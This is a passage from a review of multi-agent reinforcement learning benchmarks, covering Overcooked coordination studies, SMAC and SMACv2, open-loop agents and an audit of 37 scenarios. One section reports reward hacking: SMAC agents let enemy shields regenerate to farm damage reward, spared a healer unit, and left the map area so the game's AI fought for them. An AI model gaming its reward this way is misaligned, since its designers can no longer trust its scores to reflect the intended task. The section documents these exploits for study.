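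Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. Overall, the human-aware agents earned significantly more than the self-play agents (p = .01) and the population agents (p < .01). They earned more in three kitchens and about as much as the better alternative in the other two. The advantage was smaller than with the proxy human, perhaps because real people learn an agent's habits during a game and adjust to them.

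These figures leave out 41 games. Some were broken, and in others people seemed more interested in testing the agent than in cooking, for example by getting in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play falls just short of statistical significance (p = .06). Excluding them was reasonable, but an agent that works with the public will also meet people who test it.

Carroll and colleagues also considered whether more varied training could explain their results. The model of human play is erratic, so an agent that trains with it sees a wider variety of situations, which might help whether or not the model resembles a person. They thought this unlikely because population training should also add variety and their planning agents could handle any situation, yet both kinds of agent did badly with the proxy human. But they accepted that training on a wide enough set of situations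 might recover most of the lost reward, and suggested testing this by training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the model of human play with a crowd of artificial partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, each from a different random seed. Save three versions of each agent: the untrained one, which is close to useless, one that earns about half the final reward, and the finished one.
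2. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent with partners drawn from them at random.

The partners vary in their conventions because they come from different seeds, and in skill because they include earlier versions. They no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

Training with unskilled partners mattered a great deal. Agents trained this way delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game with a proxy human, but only 4.7 when Strouse and colleagues left out the partners' earlier versions and kept only the finished ones. With a completely untrained partner, the same change cut the average from 8.6 to 1.0. Increasing the number of training partners from 4 to 32 raised the average with the proxy human from 8.4 to 10.6, but using 128 raised it only to 10.8.

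In one trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with AI partners. Their teams delivered more soups with Fictitious Co-Play agents than with self-play agents, population agents or agents trained on a model of human play (p < .001 for each comparison). People also preferred Fictitious Co-Play agents as partners, though only slightly over the human-model agents (p = .047). One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

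The trial shows that a varied set of artificial partners can be better training partners than a crude copy of a person. It doesn't show that human data is useless, because Strouse and colleagues trained their human model on half of only five recorded games per kitchen, about a third of what Carroll and colleagues had.

Fictitious Co-Play also produces only partners that try, with varying success, to earn the game's reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a version of the game with onions and tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many extra moves, so all the skilled partners in the pool make onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may still want to make tomato soup, and the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils that plan. Strouse and colleagues had warned that their method could produce poor partners if the reward didn't match what people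 wanted.

### The Button Game

Gessler and colleagues asked why self-play agents fail with strangers in Overcooked. An agent may have learned to play badly, or its convention may clash with its partner's. Its policy may also be brittle, meaning that it fails in situations that did not come up in training, even if the partners have nothing to agree on. Gessler and colleagues count only the clash of conventions as a true coordination problem.

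They illustrate brittleness with the Button Game, a variation on the cat-and-dog game from the previous section. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of N buttons. Bob sees one of 2N light bulbs come on and guesses the animal. The team gets 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. With the buttons numbered from 0, pressing button a lights bulb

2a + b, where b = 0 for a cat and b = 1 for a dog.

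An even-numbered bulb therefore always means "cat" and an odd-numbered one always means "dog", whichever button Alice presses, so she and Bob don't need a code.

Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs in self-play. Each pair succeeded together, but the agents failed with partners from other pairs. Each Alice had settled on particular buttons, so her Bob had never learned what the other bulbs meant. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every Alice. Agents can therefore score poorly in cross-play even when the game requires no agreement between them, which makes the cross-play results from Hanabi and elsewhere harder to interpret.

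### Starting from unfamiliar situations

To see whether brittleness also explains the failures in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten ordinary self-play agents for each kitchen and ten more with a change they call state augmentation:

1. Pair all the agents with one another and record their games.
2. Save every tenth state from these games in a common pool.
3. Train each agent in self-play as usual, but start every episode from a state picked at random from the pool.
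4. Repeat the process, for ten rounds in all.

Both groups got the same total amount of training. Two different agents never trained together, so they had no chance to develop a convention by practising with each other. These are the average rewards:

| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Augmented: self-play | Augmented: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cramped Room* | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
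| *Asymmetric Advantages* | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| *Coordination Ring* | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| *Forced Coordination* | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| *Counter Circuit* | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two of the kitchens had almost no gap between self-play and cross-play to begin with. The gap fell from 61 to 8 in *Forced Coordination* and from 104 to 44 in *Counter Circuit*. Gessler and colleagues concluded that the failures come mostly from agents having seen too few situations, and that Overcooked is unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination.

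### How far does the conclusion hold?

The experiment is good evidence that brittleness causes much of the gap, but the evidence is less clear in *Coordination Ring*, where a gap of 71 remains, about a quarter of the self-play score. Some of that is because the augmented agents got better at self-play, and a few found faster routines that score around 300. But this is also the kitchen where two cooks can circle in either direction as long as they both choose the same one, a choice that a convention can settle.

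The pool of starting states is a bigger problem because it came from games among the same ten agents that were later tested. Each agent had therefore practised in situations that its future partners had produced, which designers working independently couldn't arrange. The shared pool may also have led all ten agents to the same habits, since two cooks who start an episode moving clockwise can more easily continue that way. Gessler and colleagues tested the augmented agents only with one another, so it isn't clear how well they would coordinate with other agents or with people.

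The size of the gap also depends on how researchers train the agents. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, trained agents with ordinary self-play in the same kitchens, using the same basic learning algorithm. In *Cramped Room*, where Gessler and colleagues had found almost no gap, these agents scored 253 in self-play and 187 in cross-play. In *Forced Coordination*, they scored 200 in self-play and 10 in cross-play.

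To give their agent more varied partners, Kang and colleagues trained some that lost reward for going near a particular state, such as a certain spot in the kitchen, and so had to find another way to do the job. The agent practised with these partners and with copies of itself. In *Counter Circuit* it scored 168 in cross-play, which was more than the 158 that ordinary agents scored with copies of themselves but 78 less than the 246 it scored with its own copies. In a trial with 40 people, it earned the most in all five kitchens, bumped into its partner least often per soup and got the highest ratings for how smoothly the work went.

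Their results also show why the gap between self-play and cross-play scores can mislead when reported alone. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 103 in self-play and 107 in cross-play in *Counter Circuit*, and another population method scored 38 and 43 in *Forced Coordination*. These agents have almost no gap because they do about equally poorly with every partner.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) also found that people follow several different conventions in Overcooked. The convention produced by plain self-play worked well in only half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered. The paper trained an agent with partners that followed deliberately different conventions, then tested whether its success with people came from knowing those conventions or just from having seen more situations. It attributed part of that success to the agent being more robust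 when people departed from any convention.

*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) makes a similar point about a version of Overcooked with high-level actions such as "chop" and "deliver". Many joint plans earn about the same reward, so the result depends partly on which plan each partner has in mind.

Gessler and colleagues' conclusion is therefore too strong if it means that Overcooked can't test any part of working with people. They note that the original game was a challenging test of ad-hoc teamwork, where partners differ much more in skill and strategy than agents trained by one method. Coping with a partner's unexpected actions is a large part of working with a person, even if it isn't coordination in the paper's narrower sense. Their criticism is stronger for methods meant to stop agents from inventing arbitrary codes. Both cooks can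 see the whole kitchen, so they have no private information to communicate and little reason to invent a code.

### Hidden recipes

OvercookedV2 gives the cooks something to communicate. The game picks a recipe at random, and only a cook standing near an indicator can see it. In the experiments, cooks could see just two squares in each direction and started in random positions. A correct delivery earned 20 points and a wrong one lost 20. Gessler and colleagues designed three kinds of kitchen:

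- In *Grounded Coordination*, one cook can see the recipe and the other has to make it. The first cook can press a button that displays the recipe for a while, but this costs points. It works like paying to remove the barrier in the cat-and-dog game.
- *Test-Time Protocol Formation* has no such button. The game shows when a delivery was correct, so the cooks can work out a code by trial and error as they play.
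- *Demo Cook* has neither. The cook who knows the recipe has to show it by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

Self-play agents averaged roughly 145 to 195 points with their own partners. The cross-play averages were much lower:

| Kitchen | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Grounded Coordination*, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| *Grounded Coordination*, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
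| *Test-Time Protocol*, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| *Test-Time Protocol*, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| *Demo Cook*, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| *Demo Cook*, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Two cooks who stood still for the whole game would score 0, and many of these pairs scored less. Self-play agents had avoided the points penalty for pressing the button by inventing codes, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. Agents that had not trained together did not share these codes, so they repeatedly delivered the wrong soup.

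Other-Play, which here swaps the two recipe ingredients at random, usually reduced the damage but never scored above 62. Fictitious Co-Play had the best cross-play score in four of the six kitchens, but it did badly even with copies of itself, averaging between 22 and 95. Gessler and colleagues gave each agent eight training partners instead of the original 32, which may have lowered its scores. They didn't test off-belief learning, the method they expected to do well in the kitchens with a button.

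State augmentation did far better in the simple version of *Demo Cook* than in any other kitchen, reducing the gap from 138 to 54. So even in the new version, one kitchen seems to test largely for brittleness. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses only that kitchen for its Overcooked tests, so a good result there would be weaker evidence of coordination than one in the other kitchens.

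OvercookedV2 is a better test of zero-shot coordination than the original. Gessler and colleagues left human trials to future work, so it is unknown whether the new version is also a better test of coordination with people.

### New kitchens and new partners

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha, Carvalho and colleagues ran an experiment much like the one Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019. They trained agents only in self-play but constantly changed the kitchen, using a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable layouts. When playing with people, these agents outscored population-trained agents, and people rated them above agents trained by any of the other methods.

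That supports the idea that variety matters more than human data. But the variety was limited, because every generated kitchen took its walls from one of the five standard layouts. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) sets a harder test, in which agents can train on any number of generated kitchens but don't see the test kitchens or their partners beforehand.

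Almost every method failed. The best one used a second learning program to design the training kitchens. Its agents averaged 13 points in the five standard layouts, less than the value of one soup, while agents trained on those layouts averaged 217. With unfamiliar partners, the best agents often did only slightly better than an agent that moved at random.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues also tested agents in 32 other kitchens, many of them mirrored, rotated or squeezed versions of the same room. Scores varied widely even where the same strategy would have worked. Jha and colleagues' agents, which they retrained, averaged 0.46 in these kitchens.

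These scores could have causes other than poor coordination. About a quarter of the randomly generated training kitchens were impossible to solve, and agents did badly in many test kitchens even when paired with copies of themselves. An agent that can't find its way around a new kitchen will fail whoever its partner is.

### Language models in the kitchen

Language models have had similar trouble with longer tasks. In *Collab-Overcooked* (2025), two agents with access to different equipment prepare dishes at six levels of difficulty. Between the easiest and hardest levels, success rates fell from 94% to 4% for GPT-4o and from 88% to 6% for DeepSeek-V3, both of which are now old models.

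*DuoCook* (2026) tests models that work from images in 20 three-dimensional kitchens. Five models completed between 7.5% and 35% of orders, and the best two beat a scripted program with extra information. But one model controls both cooks, so the benchmark tests planning for two bodies and can't show how separate agents coordinate.

### Does a high score mean that the cooks cooperated?

All these studies measure mainly the number of soups made. In most of the standard kitchens, one cook can make a soup alone, so a capable person can earn a respectable score while the agent does little to help. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the cooperation itself.

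They describe each action a by its preconditions, pre(a), which must be true before it can happen, and its effects, add(a), which it makes true. Two actions by different cooks are interdependent if the earlier one makes the later one possible:

add(earlier action) ⊆ pre(later action).

For example, if one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the pickup depends on the onion being there. The interdependence is "constructive" if the onion ends up in a soup and the cooks haven't just passed it back and forth.

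Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot, to play with agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play and three other methods. They used two layouts: *Forced Coordination*, where neither cook can make soup alone, and *Counter Circuit*, where either can. Reward and constructive interdependence were strongly correlated in *Forced Coordination* (r = 0.81) but only weakly in *Counter Circuit* (r = 0.19). Teams with COLE, one of the agents, averaged 76 points there with fewer than two constructive interdependencies per game.

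In *Counter Circuit*, people tried to cooperate, but the agents ignored between 70% and 98% of their attempts, and Fictitious Co-Play agents ignored the most. When paired with a scripted partner that only passed onions over the counter, Fictitious Co-Play agents never picked one up, and the team scored 0. In the 2021 trial, people had preferred these agents to every alternative.

The strong correlation in *Forced Coordination* is partly built in, since every soup there requires one cook to pass onions and a dish to the other. The metric also counts only objects that change hands, so it misses the teamwork of two cooks who share out the pots sensibly and stay out of each other's way. A person who puts an onion down just to free their hands may also appear to be offering it. So a low count doesn't prove that a team worked badly together. The ignored onions are stronger evidence of poor coordination,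 because passing onions over the counter is the faster method in *Counter Circuit*, and the agents didn't use the ones their partners passed.

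## Did high scores in StarCraft and the other games require coordination?

In most Overcooked kitchens, a team can earn a respectable score while one cook does little to help. High scores in SMAC are also doubtful evidence of coordination, although the game seems less open to this problem because its small armies have to fight together to win. By 2022, the best methods won nearly every battle on most of its maps, but *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) found that agents could win on many of those maps without seeing the battlefield. Later tests raised similar doubts about other games, though some of that evidence is weaker.

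### How QMIX combines the agents' values

Most methods tested on SMAC use centralised training with decentralised execution, so the algorithm must turn what it learns about the whole team into rules each unit can follow on its own.

One approach is to estimate the return from each joint action, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of units. On the map where five Marines fight six, each unit has 12 possible actions, so the team has 12⁵ = 248,832 joint actions. A unit also can't work out its part of the best joint action unless it knows what its teammates see.

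QMIX, the method in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), became one of the standard solutions. Each agent i has a network that gives a value Qᵢ to each of its possible actions, based on its own history. A second network, the mixer, combines the values of the chosen actions into an estimate for the team:

Q_tot = f(Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₙ; s), with ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

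The condition on the right, monotonicity, means that raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. If every unit picks its own highest-valued action, their joint action therefore has the highest Q_tot. The five Marines then compare only 60 values instead of 248,832. Training adjusts all the networks together so that Q_tot fits the team's rewards. The mixer uses the full state s, but the team doesn't need the mixer after training.

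Monotonicity also limits what QMIX can represent. Suppose two units earn 1 if both attack, 0 if neither does and −2 if only one does. A unit should attack if its partner attacks (1 instead of −2) and hold back if its partner holds back (0 instead of −2). A monotonic mixer can't represent this because it has to rank a unit's actions in the same order whatever the partner does.

Units that learn by trial and error act almost at random early in training. If each attacks a fifth of the time, its partner's average reward is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.4 for attacking and 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.4 for holding back. Both units may then learn to hold back and never find out that attacking together gives a higher reward. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation, and they developed several more complicated methods to avoid it.

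### Independent learners did just as well

In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020), Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues tested a much simpler method, independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO). Each agent treats its teammates as part of the environment and estimates the return from its own observations alone. In theory this should make learning harder, because the environment keeps changing as the teammates learn, and an agent can't always tell whether a bad result came from chance or from a teammate trying something new.

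They compared IPPO with MAPPO, a similar method whose value estimates use the full state during training. These are the median win rates after 10 million steps:

| Map | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| *corridor* (6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings) | 80% | 0% |
| *6h_vs_8z* (6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots) | 60% | 9% |
| *3s5z_vs_3s6z* (3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6) | 90% | 80% |
| *3m* (3 Marines on each side) | 100% | 99.9% |
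| *2m_vs_1z* (2 Marines against 1 Zealot) | 100% | 100% |

IPPO also beat QMIX on the three hard maps in this table. However, the MAPPO figures came from another group's early results, and Ellis and colleagues note that later work with MAPPO and a better-tuned QMIX reached near-perfect win rates on most maps. The table therefore shows that agents could do very well without central information, but not that such information is harmful. The IPPO agents also shared one set of network weights, so they were not fully independent.

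Part of IPPO's success came from a limit on how much each update can change a policy. With the settings used here, making a good action more than 20% more likely in one update doesn't improve the training objective any further. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed the limits on updates, the agents did badly on all six maps they tried, and slowing down the learning instead didn't fix this. The researchers suspect that the limit prevents disastrous updates while each agent's teammates are changing.

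In a separate hunting game, IPPO ran into the problem described above, where agents never learn to act together because acting alone is penalized. IPPO's success in SMAC suggests that this problem is uncommon there. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues think this may be because a battle lasts many steps, so units can replace one difficult simultaneous decision with a series of easier ones. For example, one unit can start shooting at an enemy and the others can join in.

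Independent learners train together, so they can still learn to fight as a team. But their success in SMAC makes it doubtful that it contained the coordination problems that more complicated methods were meant to solve.

### Winning by the clock

Ellis and colleagues went further and trained open-loop agents, which received only the current time step and their own identity number. These agents couldn't see enemies, teammates or even their own health, so they had to learn a schedule of what each unit should do at each step. The comparison agents received the usual observations as well as the time step. Both kinds could use the full state during training.

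When trained with MAPPO, the open-loop agents did as well as the fully informed ones on four maps: *2s3z* (two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side), *3s5z*, *1c3s5z* and *bane_vs_bane*. On some larger maps, such as *27m_vs_30m*, the open-loop agents did clearly worse but still won often.

Ellis and colleagues then trained open-loop QMIX agents on the maps that the open-loop MAPPO agents hadn't completely solved. The QMIX agents did well on several of these, including *2c_vs_64zg*, where the MAPPO agents had learned nothing. There were only four maps where every open-loop agent failed, and the enemy has more units in all of them: *3s5z_vs_3s6z*, *corridor*, *6h_vs_8z* and *5m_vs_6m*.

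The explanation is simple if a battle always starts in the same state and the same joint action in a given state always has the same result. Consider a team that uses its observations and never acts at random:

1. It sees the same starting position every time, so it always begins with the same joint action a₀.
2. That always leads to the same second state, where the team makes the same observations and takes the same action a₁.
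3. The whole battle therefore follows one list of actions, a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on.

A second team that could see only the clock could follow this list and get the same result. Each unit's limited view of the map also wouldn't matter, because nothing outside that view could change what the unit should do. SMAC isn't perfectly deterministic, but many maps seem close enough for this argument to hold.

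The open-loop agents still received some information about the battle, because SMAC lets a unit choose an attack only if the target is within range. Ellis and colleagues report removing this filter only in a later experiment. An agent with a fixed order of preference among its targets could therefore move on to the second when the first died, without seeing either of them. That would be a small reaction to the battle, and it may explain some of the wins.

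A second test measured how well the time step alone could predict the team values that QMIX had learned. The typical error was 5–10% of the average value for most of a battle and peaked at about 15%, not much more than when the prediction could use all the available information. This is weaker evidence than the win rates, because a team's expected return depends heavily on how much of the battle is left, and even a small error could hide the difference between a good action and a bad one.

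Open-loop teams do act together, since three units can follow a schedule in which they all shoot the same enemy at step 12. But they learn that schedule during training, and no unit has to respond to a teammate during the battle. Finding a good joint plan is hard, and SMAC does test whether an algorithm can find one. On many maps, though, a high win rate is poor evidence that the agents can adjust to one another.

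### Random battles in SMACv2

Ellis and colleagues' new benchmark makes each battle different in two ways and also changes what the units can do:

- The game picks each team's units at random from three types. In even fights, both sides get the same mix.
- Units start in random places. In some battles the enemy's positions mirror the allies', and in others the enemy surrounds them.
- Each type of unit has its own sight and attack range, mostly taken from StarCraft II, where SMAC gave every type the same ones.

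An agent no longer knows before the battle what kind of unit it will control or where it will be, so no fixed schedule of actions can work. The open-loop agents failed to learn a good policy on any of the new maps. QMIX and MAPPO won roughly half their battles when the sides were equal, but very few when their 20 units faced 23. MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically, so even here central information about the battle seems to have added little.

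With random starts, agents have to look at the battle, but they may not need information from their teammates. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability "meaningful" when an agent's decision depends on something that a teammate can see but the agent can't see or infer. They found little of this in SMAC. Units start close together and can see farther than they can shoot, so a unit can usually find a target by itself.

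Ellis and colleagues added a separate test in which units depend on what their teammates see. The first unit to spot an enemy can see it normally for the rest of the battle. For each other unit, a single random draw decides whether it can see that enemy, with probability p that it can. Ellis and colleagues recommend setting p to 0, so that only the first unit can see the enemy. They also removed the filter on possible attacks, because it would have revealed which enemies were in range.

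In these battles, six allies fight five enemies. At p = 1, where every agent can see every enemy in range, the agents came close to solving some maps. At p = 0 they struggled to reach even modest win rates, and they did little better at p = 0.5. The drop suggests that sharing information would help a lot, and that agents trained with QMIX and MAPPO had not learned to share it well.

SMACv2 tests whether a team can handle new battles, but agents still fight alongside the teammates they trained with, so it doesn't test whether they can work with unfamiliar ones.

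### An enemy with one order

SMAC's enemy army is also more predictable than its designers described. They said that StarCraft II's built-in AI controlled it at the "very difficult" level. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) built *SMAClite*, a lightweight copy of SMAC that runs without StarCraft II, and thought the enemy's behaviour in SMAC looked too simple for that level.

To check, they had agents play at random on three SMAC maps, keeping the random seed fixed while changing the difficulty setting. The enemy behaved identically every time, and the agents' rewards matched to at least ten decimal places. Behavior and rewards stayed the same even after they removed the AI opponent from the game.

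Michalski and colleagues concluded that the built-in AI never gives the enemy units an order. Instead, a short script in each map sends them to a set point, usually where the allies start, and makes them attack anything they meet on the way. Individual units still choose targets and move around obstacles automatically, but no AI commands them as a group. The experiment covered only three maps, but the others probably work the same way because every map file contains the script.

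An agent can learn to beat this one order without learning to fight other opponents. *MARPO* (2025), which introduces a new training method, attributes overfitting and poor generalisation to SMAC's lack of varied opponents. *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this lack with a version of the benchmark that has several scripted enemy strategies, switches between them at random and lets researchers train agents to control the enemy side.

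Other researchers have built on it. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses mixed-opponent versions of three familiar maps, including *2s3z*, where a schedule had been enough to beat the original enemy. *SLICR* (2026) goes beyond scripted opponents by training enemy teams with three different learning methods and then freezing them.

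If the enemy's strategy varies, the same opening can lead to different battles, so a fixed schedule of actions becomes less useful. But varying the enemy doesn't test whether an agent can work with different teammates. An agent might adapt well to a new opponent while still relying on habits that only its own team shares.

### Earning more reward without playing better

SMAC's scoring also led agents to behave in ways its designers did not want. By default, a team earns reward for the damage it does, plus 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning. SMAC then scales the total so that a perfect battle should earn 20.

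*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts from researchers whose agents found unexpected solutions. One came from the SMAC paper's lead author, Mikayel Samvelyan. Enemy units of the Protoss race have shields that recover over time, and the reward counted damage to shields. Agents learned to leave these units alive, let their shields recover and damage them again.

Agents can raise their score by letting enemy shields recover and removing them again. Suppose the enemy has five units, each with a combined 100 points of health and shields. A perfect battle is worth 500 + 5 × 10 + 200 = 750, which is scaled to 20. If the agents let 150 points of shield recover and remove them again, they earn an extra 150/750 × 20 = 4, a fifth more than the intended maximum.

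The developers fixed this exploit, but Michalski and colleagues found a similar one in SMAClite. On a map where the enemy has a medical unit, their agents killed that unit last and sometimes stopped shooting at other enemies so that it could heal them. Their average reward was 24.63, well above the intended maximum of 20. The original SMAC code subtracts enemy healing from the reward, so letting enemies heal wouldn't raise the score there.

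In another early SMAC experiment, with no reward for damage, agents learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units. The game's own AI then took over and fought for them. Jakob Foerster, who gave Dharna and colleagues this account, said training seemed to be going well because rewards were rising, until the researchers looked at what the agents were doing. The developers changed the boundary to prevent this.

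Win rates reveal some of these problems, since a team that never finishes off the enemy runs out of time and loses. They wouldn't reveal that agents had spared the medical unit until the end, or that units had handed control to another program, because a team can do either and still win.

### An audit of 37 scenarios

To see whether these doubts apply more widely, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined 37 scenarios from seven groups of environments, including Hanabi, SMAX (a reimplementation of SMAC that doesn't use StarCraft II) and both versions of Overcooked. They tested whether agents have to use their history to infer what they can't see and coordinate using private information, as the Dec-POMDP model assumes.

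In their first test, Tessera and colleagues compare agents that have a memory with agents that react only to their current observation. The memory is a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step. They trained both kinds of agent with IPPO and MAPPO, using ten random seeds, and paired the runs that were otherwise alike. They count memory as useful only if the agents with memory score significantly higher (p < .05) and their actions depend on their history.

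To check that second condition, they use conditional mutual information, which measures how much one thing helps predict another beyond what a third already reveals. For memory, this is

I(history; action | observation) = U(action | observation) − U(action | observation, history),

where U is the uncertainty about the action, measured in bits.

For example, imagine a cook who saw a recipe a few steps ago and now stands between a box of onions and a box of tomatoes. The recipe is no longer in sight, and either one was equally likely. Someone who knows only what the cook sees now has to guess between two equally likely actions, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the cook picks the right ingredient 90% of the time, someone who also knows the recipe faces an uncertainty of only

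−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The cook's history therefore reduces the uncertainty by 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the recipe were still on display, the current observation alone would reduce the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the history would add nothing and the measure would be 0.

Tessera and colleagues use three similar measures for coordination:

- Private information: does what one agent has seen help predict a teammate's action, beyond everything the teammate has seen?
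- Simultaneous coordination: does one agent's action help predict a teammate's action at the same step, beyond what both can currently see?
- Coordination over time: does one agent's past help predict a teammate's next action, beyond the teammate's own past?

They compare each result with a baseline in which they shuffle every agent's actions within an episode. A scenario passes if any agent trained by any of the methods scores above the average for the shuffled data. These are the numbers of scenarios that passed:

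| | Hanabi | Overcooked | OvercookedV2 | SMAX, older maps | SMAX, SMACv2-style maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Memory improves the score** | 0 of 1 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 9 | 3 of 3 |
| **Private information** | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 9 of 11 | 6 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| **Simultaneous coordination** | 0 of 1 | 5 of 5 | 9 of 11 | 4 of 9 | 0 of 3 |
| **Coordination over time** | 1 of 1 | 2 of 5 | 11 of 11 | 6 of 9 | 2 of 3 |

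Memory improved the score in 16 of the 37 scenarios, or 43.2%. Three simple worlds with moving particles formed the only group in which every scenario passed every test. In one, a speaker sees the goal but can't move, and has to guide a listener to it by sending messages over a narrow channel.

### What the audit can and can't establish

Some of the zeros in the table are unsurprising. In the original Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so they have little to remember. Hanabi's program keeps track of past hints for the player, which removes much of the need for memory. Hanabi players also take turns, so they can hardly coordinate by acting at the same moment. The audit includes only one Hanabi scenario, the two-player game.

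Other results depend on how the agents were trained as much as on the games. In the *Asymmetric Advantages* kitchen, agents with memory typically scored 220 points less than agents without it. An agent can always ignore its memory, so the gap must come from how well the two kinds of agent learned. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their tests describe agents trained with IPPO and MAPPO, and that other algorithms might behave differently. The result of 0 of 11 for OvercookedV2 means these agents did not benefit from memory, but agents trained with a better algorithm might.

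The information measures are less reliable than the score comparison. A memoryless agent's action depends only on what it currently sees, so its history should not help explain that action. On *3s5z*, however, history explained an estimated 0.07 of the uncertainty for memoryless IPPO agents and 0.05 for MAPPO agents with memory. Tessera and colleagues warn that the estimates are biased when data is limited and use the shuffled baseline to correct for this. But a result only has to exceed the baseline's average, which is easy, especially for the best of several agents and methods.

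A deeper problem with the private information measure is that its true value should always be zero once it fully accounts for the agent's own history and current observation. When agents act separately, a teammate's knowledge can affect an agent only through what that agent has observed. A positive result therefore probably means that the estimate missed some of what the agent knew. It may still be a rough sign that teammates' knowledge matters, since positive results appeared in far more OvercookedV2 kitchens, which have hidden recipes, than original Overcooked kitchens.

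Tessera and colleagues also found it in the same share of older and newer SMAX maps, and suggest that SMACv2's redesign may not have made private information more important. But the redesign randomized teams and starting positions mainly to defeat fixed schedules. A separate SMACv2 test with hidden enemies was meant to make private information matter, and the audit didn't include it.

### Why memory can help where a clock is enough

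The audit found that memory helps on all nine older SMAX maps, but Ellis and colleagues' agents won on many of the same maps in SMAC when they saw only the timestep and their own ID number. The two findings are compatible because the audit's memoryless agents had observations but couldn't count steps, so they lacked the timing information that Ellis and colleagues' agents were given.

An agent with memory can use it as a clock and follow a schedule, such as "retreat for five steps, then attack", while a memoryless agent can't tell two moments apart if they look the same. The gains from memory were largest on *2s3z* and *3s5z*, two of the maps where the clock alone had been enough in SMAC. That fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since memory also helps agents keep track of enemies that move out of sight. Giving the memoryless agents a clock would help separate the two explanations.

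The experiments also measure different things. A winning open-loop team proves that a good schedule exists for that map. The audit measures which of two kinds of agent scores higher after a fixed amount of training, and memory can make learning easier even if a good solution doesn't require it. Every open-loop agent failed on four maps, and three of those are among the nine, so the results don't conflict on those three.

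Finally, SMAX is a different program from SMAC, and small differences in starting positions or enemy behaviour could make a fixed schedule less effective. A result from one may not hold for the other, so the same test needs to be run on both.

### Blind agents and unfamiliar partners

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues), connects these results to the problem of private conventions in Hanabi. The group designed a Prediction Game in which four agents each choose an action at every step and predict what the others will choose. Each agent sees only what its two neighbours did on the previous step, and all four share a reward for correct predictions.

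The title refers to the Markov property, which holds when the current state contains everything needed to predict what happens next. An agent that sees only part of the state has to make up for what is missing, and in this game that should mean working out how its partners behave. To see whether agents did this, the researchers also trained "blind" agents that received no observations at all, not even a clock. They then replaced two of the four agents with programs that cycle through their actions in a fixed pattern. These are the average scores:

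| | With training partners | With two fixed programs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| No memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, with a recurrent network | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, without one | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did almost as well as the others because all four had learned simple, predictable patterns of action. The agents that could see made little use of what they saw. When the partners changed, sight and memory barely helped.

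In a third experiment, the researchers trained new agents with the fixed programs from the start. Each program began every game at a random point in its cycle, so an agent couldn't memorise the sequence and had to work out where in the cycle its partner was. Agents with memory learned to do this well. Memoryless agents did worse, and blind agents failed. The agents with memory could have learned to watch their partners in the first version of the game too, but they had no reason to.

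Tessera and colleagues also tested Hanabi, SMACv2-style maps and simulated robots whose body parts are separate agents. Blind agents moved some of the robots fairly well. In Hanabi, agents relied heavily on their observations, but those with memory scored about the same as those without. The observations included the whole discard pile and the record of hints, so a version of Hanabi that showed less might require more memory. On the SMACv2-style map, memory helped a great deal.

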